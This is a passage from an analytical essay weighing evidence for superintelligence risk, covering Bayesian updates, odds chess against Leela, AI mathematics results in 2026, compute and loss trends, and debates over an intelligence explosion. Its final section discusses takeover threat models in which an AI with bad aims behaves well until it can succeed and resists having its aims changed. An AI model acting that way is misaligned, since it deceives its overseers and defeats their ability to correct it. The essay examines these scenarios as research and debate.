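The observation doesn't refute the theory outright in either case, because that would require a probability of zero. With a probability of 0.9, however, it barely changes anyone's estimate, so people who started at 5% and 90% will still be about as far apart as before. Much of the dispute between Barnett and colleagues and their critics is about which of the two numbers is right. The essay has strong evidence if an AI with dangerous aims should already have shown them, but almost none if even a dangerous AI would behave well for now.

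Many weak observations can add up. Twenty-one independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.95, would lower the theory's probability from 50% to about 25%. But a million polite conversations with one model are far from independent, because if the model has learned to act helpful, it will do so in nearly all of them.

Choosing a prediction after the fact can shield a theory from evidence against it. If someone would have said 0.3 in advance but says 0.9 once the chatbots turn out to be helpful, the theory's probability ends up 25 percentage points higher, even though they have learned nothing that justifies the change. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of essentially this. Writing the probabilities down beforehand prevents it.

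The less good behaviour would count against a theory, the less bad behaviour can count in its favour. Suppose the probability of helpful chatbots is 90% if the dangerous-aims theory is true, so the probability of unhelpful ones is 10%, compared with 5% if the rival theory is true. Seeing unhelpful chatbots would then double the odds of the dangerous-aims theory, raising its probability from 50% to 67%. If the theory had instead made helpful chatbots only 30% likely, its probability would rise to 93%. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't treat the six cases of misbehaviour as strong evidence for their view while treating the general good behaviour as no evidence. They can consistently say that misbehaviour is much more informative because it is rarer, but they must still count the good behaviour as some evidence against their view.

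They also warn that lessons from language models may not apply to a superintelligence, which might rewrite itself or be built using a completely new method. If so, the lessons from misbehaviour may not apply either.

### What it means to rest on axioms

Kelly concluded that a belief built on five unsupported assumptions is "more akin to a religious belief". But every argument has premises that it doesn't prove, including Kelly's own case for trade-offs between kinds of thinking. Finding those premises shows only where an argument could fail, and a premise isn't improbable just because nobody has tested it.

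Premises 1 to 5 are claims about the world, so unlike mathematical axioms, they need evidence. Weak support for a premise limits how confident anyone can be in the conclusion, however careful the reasoning. Premise 1 has a great deal of support. The strong form of premise 5 has much less, so a valid argument is not enough to show that extinction is nearly certain. The weak form needs very little support, and it is enough to make the danger worth investigating.

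Ceglowski began his talk with a similar question that people settled without a test. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, which would have left no chance to learn from the mistake. They calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory, and they could trust the calculation because they already understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Barnett and colleagues ask for this kind of support, in which a forecast about something new follows from a theory that people have tested on something old. No theory of how neural networks acquire aims is yet good enough for anyone to calculate in the same way whether superintelligence would be dangerous or safe.

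## Evidence from fields where machines far surpass people

Narrow superhuman systems are the closest thing to a superintelligence that anyone has observed. They are relevant to two premises of the argument for danger: that ability can extend beyond the human level, and that a system far beyond that level would beat people in the contests that matter. They reveal little about what a superintelligence would aim for, since a chess program plays to win only because its developers built it to.

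### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it is easier to predict that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, will win than to predict its moves. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at least as well as it does. On their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they extend this to AIs that act in the real world, arguing that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its aims.

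Being able to predict the winner but not the moves can look paradoxical, because the moves determine the result. Their explanation is that the rules of chess fix which positions are winning, but no mind can trace all the consequences of the rules. A surprising move by a stronger player therefore suggests that the observer has missed something about the position. Many sequences of moves also lead to the same result. If an amateur has a 30% chance of guessing each of Stockfish's moves, the chance of guessing 40 in a row is about one in a billion trillion, but the amateur can still be almost certain who will win.

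Chess ratings, known as Elo ratings, put a number on that confidence. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The expected score is 0.5 for equal players, 0.91 for a player 400 points ahead and 0.99 for one 800 points ahead. An average of 0.99 could mean 98 wins and two draws in 100 games.

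The size of the programs' lead over people is harder to measure. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 2882 as the highest rating any person has reached, and 3558 as the rating of the best program in July 2020. The formula turns that gap into an expected score of 0.98, but the two ratings come from separate pools of players, and only differences within a pool are meaningful. Adding 300 points to every program's rating would not change the predictions for games between programs, but it would widen the apparent gap with people by 300.

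Both players in Yudkowsky and Soares's example also start with the same pieces, but a machine in conflict with humanity might start with far fewer resources than people have.

### Playing without a knight, a rook or a queen

Ordinary matches between people and chess programs have been too one-sided to be interesting for more than 20 years, according to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024). The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, therefore let it play at odds, meaning it starts without one of its pieces. A knight is conventionally worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Between strong players, losing one of these pieces for nothing usually decides the game.

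| Leela starts without | Opponents | Minutes per player | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Grandmaster David Navara, March 2024 | Mostly 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A knight | Grandmaster Awonder Liang, December 2024 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| A knight | Liang, rest of the match | Longer | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | 3 | 39 | 11 | 9 |
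| A rook | 17 strong players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 | 18 | 8 | 5 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025), so the difference between their results mostly reflects changes to the program. Between the two matches, the developers had trained a new network on games played at knight odds against a program that imitates strong human play. A program that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing between losing moves, but the retrained one steers toward positions where people tend to make mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, finding the best move matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, even if that means giving up more pawns.

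Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, thinks the style would also help against other programs. A side that is behind and avoids even exchanges stays behind by, say, nine to eight instead of five to four. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Nakamura lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. He drew the match in which it started without a queen, although that match was bullet chess, where players have only about a minute for the whole game.

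More time helps people a great deal. In Jerusalem, Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once, while its opponents had 90 minutes each. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates that without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2321 there, but like one rated 2909 in three-minute games against the top grandmasters. Between two ordinary players, a gap that size gives the stronger one about 97% of the points. Even with 90 minutes, everyone who beat Leela in Jerusalem played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with over 90%. The project estimates that in slow games, Leela would be an even match for a player rated about 2400 if it starts without a rook, and about 2600 if it starts without a knight. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, a former American champion rated 2473, did slightly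 better than that estimate predicts, leading an eight-game match at knight odds by 4 to 3 with one game left (Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025).

Larger handicaps show the limits of superior skill. In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to win a series of 30 blitz games in which Leela played without a queen and the human without a knight. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, eventually won by 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on the first day. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that beating the program took more than 70 moves on average, and that the program's results would noticeably decline with each extra minute on the clock.

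People have also found ways around Leela's skill. Leela will usually accept a draw by repetition if it is still far behind. An amateur who joined Kaufman's discussion drew five of 14 games at rook odds, several of them by blocking the position with pawns and shuffling his king between two squares. He won none, but a draw would be good enough for people who only wanted to keep an AI from taking over. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how a patient player can keep trying sharp openings until one works, but this requires being able to lose and start again.

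Against a perfect opponent, no amount of skill would make up for a missing queen. Leela can win without one only because people make mistakes, especially in complicated positions and under time pressure. Politics and war are more complicated than chess, which should favour the machine, but people can sometimes slow events down, which a chess player cannot. Even without its queen, Leela has most of its army. A king on its own can never win, because it cannot give checkmate. An AI with no money, no network access and nobody willing to help it would be closer to the lone king than to any handicap that Kaufman has tested.

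### How long machines took to cross the human range

If people were near the limit of what is possible, we would expect machines' progress to slow as they approached the level of the best humans. AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, has estimated how long machines took to get from beginner to top human level in chess, and how much further they went. It has companion pages on Go, English draughts, the video game StarCraft and ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph.

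| Field | From beginner to the top of the human range | Further progress, up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years | 14 years or more |
| Go | More than 30 years | 3 years |
| English draughts | About 38 years | 13 years, ending in perfect play |
| StarCraft | About 21 years, to high professional level | 2 years |
| ImageNet | 3 years, from an untrained to a trained person | 5 years |

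Machines kept improving beyond the human level in all of these fields. The best chess program's rating first passed the best human's in 2006, and by 2020 it had risen by more than 650 points. AI Impacts treats progress as over in only one of the five fields, draughts, where machines had reached the best possible level of play. This supports the premise that there is room for improvement above human ability, although a list of fields where machines have surpassed people leaves out any where they got stuck.

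The time machines took to cross the human range varied too much across these cases to give a useful estimate for a new field. Some of the dates are also rough. The chess figure starts with a 1957 program whose beginner-level rating comes from a graph with no stated source. It ends in 2006 rather than 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't show that the machine was the stronger player overall.

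AI progressed much faster in mathematics than in board games. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open problems. Five years earlier, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), every AI system had trouble with simple word problems for schoolchildren. The systems that made this jump were mostly general language models, whereas AlphaZero could only play board games.

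### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A machine might win because it calculates more, or because it has ideas that people lack. Whether people can learn such ideas matters for quality superintelligence, which some expect to be beyond human understanding. AlphaZero is a good test case because it learned chess without studying human games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025). AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and the researchers searched those numbers for patterns that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero preferred from the alternatives it had considered. They kept only patterns that another AI could learn from examples and that contained something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. They then made puzzles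 from positions that clearly illustrated each pattern.

Four grandmasters took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. They first tried to solve a set of puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Those percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before they saw AlphaZero's calculations and 24 out of 52 afterward.

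In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around the opponent's king. In one variation, this lets AlphaZero give up its queen a few moves later and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever.

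The improvement is encouraging, but the experiment was small. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle. No comparison group of grandmasters did both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so some of the gain could come from practice or from an easier second set. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a puzzle on the same idea afterwards. Schut and colleagues also observed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test but then chose another.

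A more basic limitation is that the researchers had filtered out ideas that were hard to teach, so the study can show that some of AlphaZero's ideas are within human reach, but not that all of them are. Learning the ideas also didn't make anyone a match for the program, because beating it still requires outplaying it move after move. People might similarly understand a superintelligence's strategy once somebody explained it, but still be unable to counter it in time.

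### Mathematics in 2026

The same question can be tested outside games, in mathematics. In July 2026, an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this quantity is the same everywhere and not zero, another polynomial map reverses the first. The model found a three-dimensional map that meets this condition but that no polynomial map reverses.

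A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared on a Sunday afternoon, and others had verified it by the next morning in London, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it can be checked extremely quickly but is highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

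On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues report that a typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Computer-checkable proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for research mathematics.

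The most striking of the October results was a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis. Certain solutions of an equation, known as the zeros of the zeta function, determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. They all lie in a strip of width 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in slivers along the edges that get thinner farther along the strip. OpenAI's model ruled out the outer eighth on each side. Six weeks later, in November, Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis. The October result limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10²⁴ to roughly 10²¹, and the November proof limits it to about 10¹².

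Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to check by reading. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Lean's maintainers certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By 25 November there was a 76,000-line version, which Michael Rubinstein also checked and confirmed, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

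A few solved famous problems could be a lucky streak, so djbinder counted solutions among the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. Thirty-two were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. An older estimate gives a similar picture of the pace before AI. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that well-known conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, about a third of one problem in a list of 100 would be solved in six months. The two lists differ and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own, but no plausible correction would explain a difference this large.

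Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's October papers, the share was also about a fifth (78 out of 372). djbinder therefore found no support for the suspicion that AI had mainly been disproving false conjectures, which takes only a single counterexample. Most of the results are proofs that something holds in every case, which a machine cannot get by trying cases one at a time.

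So far, mathematicians have learned from AI results, much as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in May 2026, and within a week people had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Models have also learned from mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his own, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He was stunned, and called the solutions deeply creative. A machine that surprises experts by using their own methods in unexpected places is doing something new that people can still understand.

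These systems still fail often. OpenAI's model produced publishable results on only about 9% of the problems it tried, and people directed some of the best work, including the Riemann proof. But no single mathematician could come close to that 9%, and if each attempt takes few resources, a system that usually fails can still produce results faster than a whole profession.

So far, the results have given people little power over anything outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October papers. He expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them, or once they let AI understand and apply them as well.

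### Clear rules and checkable results

Chess and mathematics have exact rules, and people can often check answers they could not have found themselves. Such checks help a machine improve, because it can make millions of attempts and have each one reliably checked without waiting for a person. They also let a company pose 4,000 problems and publish only the successes. In a field without such checks, somebody would have to sort the good answers from the convincing bad ones, and that person's judgement could limit how much the machine improves.

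The same feature makes superhuman ability easy to recognise. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that its collection of unsolved problems includes only those whose solutions a computer can verify, so that nobody has to read every AI-written proof. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is much easier to establish the truth there than at the frontier of science or medicine. The best evidence of superhuman ability therefore comes from checkable fields, and would even if machines were equally good in other fields. A lack of such evidence about diplomacy could mean that machines are worse at it, or only that nobody knows how to measure their ability.

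Even mathematics is only partly checkable, because a computer can check a proof but not whether the definitions it relies on were worth inventing. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) argues that mathematicians' real product is understanding, with theorems as a by-product. He says that his second-best theorem is easy to prove once the preliminary definitions are right.

Computer security is more like chess, since an attack either gets into the system or doesn't, and an attacker can practise on copies. Much of programming is similar, as is the part of AI research that aims to raise a measurable score. Yudkowsky's prediction that the methods behind the Riemann proof will carry over to anything testable is most plausible in these fields. Medicine has good tests, but a trial of a new drug can take years and each patient can take part only once. In politics, war and running large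 organisations, people often disagree about whether a decision was right even after they know the outcome, and nobody can replay events with a different decision.

A machine trying to take control from people would probably need both kinds of skill. It might break into computers using skills it had practised millions of times, but it would also have to predict how governments would respond to an attack unlike any before it. Results in chess and mathematics are evidence that machines can far surpass people at breaking into computers, but much weaker evidence that they can do so at predicting such a response.

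## Inference from trends and from weaker systems

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so people reason about it from what they can observe. Forecasts of when it might arrive mostly extrapolate from AI's past progress, and arguments about whether it would be safe often start from how current models behave.

### Ten years of growth in computing power

Forecasters have had the most success with the resources that go into AI. Genewein and colleagues multiply three growth rates. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for one decade. Better algorithms have also cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Together that makes

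1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". All three rates are uncertain, and over ten years a modest change in one of them makes an enormous difference.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue, rounded down | 10 | 10 billion |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate | 22.5 | 33 trillion |
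| Spending on hardware stops growing | 4.5 | 3.4 million |

Some conclusions require only extrapolating a trend. If the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, a workload that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford a run that only a few companies can afford now, even if AI never learned to do anything new.

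To get from there to superintelligence, a forecaster also has to say which abilities the extra computing power would bring, and Genewein and colleagues call that question hard to answer. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, tenfold yearly growth in computing power produces one step a year, or ten steps in a decade. If ability grows in proportion to computing power, it grows tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold in a decade. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between.

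### What a falling loss predicts

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is a closer measure of ability than computing power is. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR, which published the analysis, now says the decline was four to ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the lines.

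*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of 0.76. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Which rate to use depends on why the line bent. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks public information explains most of the bend. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with spare computing power to use up. If so, the steep stretch should end when the backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend comes from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this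 but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

Even someone who knew a model's future loss exactly would not know what the model could do. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can say in advance which loss corresponds to which level of chess skill, let alone to the ability to kill everyone (If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*). Developers have to run the model to find out. When OpenAI's chart appeared, Yudkowsky said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted where capabilities would fall on it.

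OpenAI's record mostly supports his view. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. Anyone who relied on the loss curve in 2023 would have badly underestimated that progress. Techkoll reports the opposite mismatch in 2026, when loss began to fall much faster but two indexes of capability showed no matching change in trend. In a rough research note, METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer, which affects test scores but not loss.

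The argument is weaker against short-range forecasts of test scores, because people can check how scores have changed with computing power and extend the trend slightly. But a system can score well on a test without being as useful in practice. METR's *Notes*, a list of informal research updates, includes a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

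If nobody can match losses to abilities, nobody can predict a date for dangerous AI either, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They compare their position with that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first one would be ready in six years (If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*). Szilard, though, could use a theory of chain reactions to predict what would happen once enough uranium was in one place, and nobody has a comparable theory for loss.

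### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Many forecasts of superintelligence assume that progress will speed up once AI does the research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Thorstad argues that this assumption has too little support. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, and he doesn't say that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. He gives five reasons to doubt the growth rates that the claim assumes.

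1. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and heads to infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such a claim should start with a low probability.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs. In the 2000s it led to less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but the research productivity behind those doublings fell 18-fold.
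3. One bottleneck is enough to slow everything, just as waiting for experiments limits what a faster thinker can gain.
4. Physical limits close off some routes. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and new chip factories cost billions.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware under it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

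Thorstad also warns about fitting curves. A well-known 1960 model of hyperbolic growth, fitted to world population data, predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed.

Thorstad's fifth reason depends heavily on the choice of units. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply the ratio of points won to points lost by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade is improving linearly in rating points but exponentially in that ratio, and nothing about chess makes either the right measure of intelligence. Claims that intelligence is growing exponentially also depend on the choice of units, so the objection applies to both sides. Thorstad has a stronger argument when he asks people who talk of thousandfold increases to say what has increased.

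The third and fourth reasons show that growth must eventually slow, but not at what point, and a process can go very far before it reaches a limit. The second reason is the best supported by data. It also applies directly to self-improvement, because making AI better is a research problem, and the easy discoveries come first whether people or AI systems are looking for them.

### Chalmers on Turing, Bostrom on Moore's law

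Thorstad then examines two philosophers' arguments for an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers argued in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, each generation of AI improves on the last by at least as much as the last improved on its predecessor. His evidence was that Alan Turing, whose design ability differed only a little from an average person's, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important.

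Thorstad raises two objections, and both seem right. The first is that this is one observation from the start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that the proportion would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. The second is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer.

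Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He writes

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance,

where optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of improvement takes. Suppose that the system does the work itself, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows exponentially, perhaps quite slowly. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so that improvement becomes easier the more of it there has been.

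Bostrom defends this assumption with Moore's law. If transistor counts doubled every 18 months while effort stayed about constant, then recalcitrance must have been falling. But effort did not stay constant, as the 18-fold fall in productivity shows, and more transistors are not the same as more intelligence. With those corrections, the history of chips suggests that recalcitrance rises. Bostrom also points to likely improvements such as faster hardware and larger collections of training data. Thorstad accepts that these will help but replies that they do not imply growth fast enough, for long enough, to produce an explosion. Bostrom offers no evidence for his remaining suggestions, such as that a single clever insight could produce superintelligence in one leap.

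This is an effective criticism of Bostrom's use of history. It leaves open how hard it would be to improve AI software, which is a different task from shrinking transistors.

### How fast returns may diminish

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer sceptics like Thorstad in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish the strong hypothesis he attacks from a weaker one that needs less growth. They argue that the weaker one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also defend the strong hypothesis, using a model in which ideas do get harder to find.

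The model depends on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AIs do the research on a fixed amount of hardware, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of the research, and slows if *r* is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and that twice as many researchers do twice as much work.

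| *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79% as long | 2 years 2 months |
| 1.08 | 95% as long | 4 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 119% as long | 12 years |

So falling research productivity, Thorstad's second reason, is compatible with an explosion if it falls slowly enough. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson estimate *r* from the history of several kinds of software. For programs that solve linear programming problems (finding the best plan under a set of constraints), their draft gave about 1.5, but a reader pointed out that the study they used also gives a median of about 1.08. Both figures are above 1, but the lower one is close enough to 1 that a modest error would reverse the conclusion, and nobody knows whether AI research has the same *r* as linear programming.

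Two assumptions in the model favour an explosion. The first is that researchers' thinking alone drives progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that experiments probably matter a great deal too, and that better software may not make them much cheaper to run. If so, the model overstates the case for an explosion. The second assumption is that a thousand copies of an AI researcher are worth a thousand researchers. A critic of the draft objected that human researchers differ in their ideas and training, while the copies would be identical. Kirk-Giannini answered that a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates, whereas every copy is as good as the original. The critic replied that if copies of one engineer made up the whole staff, they would all share her blind spots. Kirk-Giannini has a point about talent,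 but it doesn't answer the objection about blind spots.

The lower rows of the table support the weaker hypothesis. Even without acceleration, software would become a thousand times as efficient in five years. Thorstad would call that ordinary exponential growth, but regulators might still struggle to keep up.

### The evidence from 2026

When Thorstad wrote, AI did little AI research. In November 2026, after an investigation inside the company, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR concluded that most of the extra speed probably came from AI's own contribution to research, and it saw no bottleneck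 or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations.

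A rival explanation is that the speedup came from a new training method. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's findings by comparing OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company sped up once, as one would expect if Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models. A one-time gain from a new method doesn't compound, so if this explanation is right, Cotra's extrapolation fails.

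Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each link in the feedback loop. Better models now supply far more research labour than he had expected. That labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, although the growth of computing power has not accelerated. He thinks this rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would cancel the benefit from the start, though it could still do so later. He also notes that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up needs another explanation, such as that a given amount of research now yields more progress than people thought, which would itself make an explosion more likely. Overall, Davidson, one of the hypothesis's main defenders, moves moderately towards expecting an explosion but writes that it "still could go either way".

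Anthropic's figures also offer some support for Thorstad's view. Its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, according to METR's notes, while progress has only doubled. Lines of code are a crude measure of research, but one would expect this kind of gap if Thorstad's fifth reason is right.

On balance, the data of 2026 favour Kirk-Giannini and Davidson on the weaker hypothesis. Progress sped up in the period when AI began to do a substantial share of the research, and the diminishing returns that Thorstad expected have not slowed it yet. The strong hypothesis remains about as unsupported as he said. It requires acceleration to continue through many further rounds, and one doubling of speed, whose cause is disputed, is weak evidence about whether there will be a tenth. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers, that a single point on a curve can't show how the curve continues,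 also applies to METR's finding.

### Methods that must work the first time

If the trend does lead to superintelligence, whether people could control it would depend on methods that developers can so far test only on weaker systems. Barnett and colleagues quote a book passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares call this the central difficulty.

1. Before a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist having its aims changed.
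2. After that point, if it tried to kill everyone, it would succeed.
3. People can therefore test their methods only before that point, since a failed test afterwards would leave nobody to learn from it.
4. So the methods have to work on the first AI past that point, on the first try.

Barnett and colleagues reply that nothing suggests such a sharp division. They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They argue that AIs will likewise go through a long stage when they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that people will be able to watch for problems and correct them. Engineers made cars and aircraft safer in this way. Language models also became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because companies released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

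Yudkowsky and Soares answer a version of this with a story about dragons. If people tried to enslave young dragons, the speed at which the dragons grew up wouldn't matter, because once grown they would act together to kill their masters. As Barnett and colleagues say, dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing up slowly would help.

The argument doesn't need a sharp jump in capability, because even with smooth growth, some AI will be the first that could win. Smooth growth does make earlier tests more informative. If each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, developers will have tested their methods on something very like the first dangerous model. But the model's situation may still change abruptly. One extra vote hardly changes the size of a party, but it can turn a minority into a majority, and a party may behave quite differently once it can pass laws. Similarly,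 an AI with bad aims would have little reason to act on them until it could succeed.

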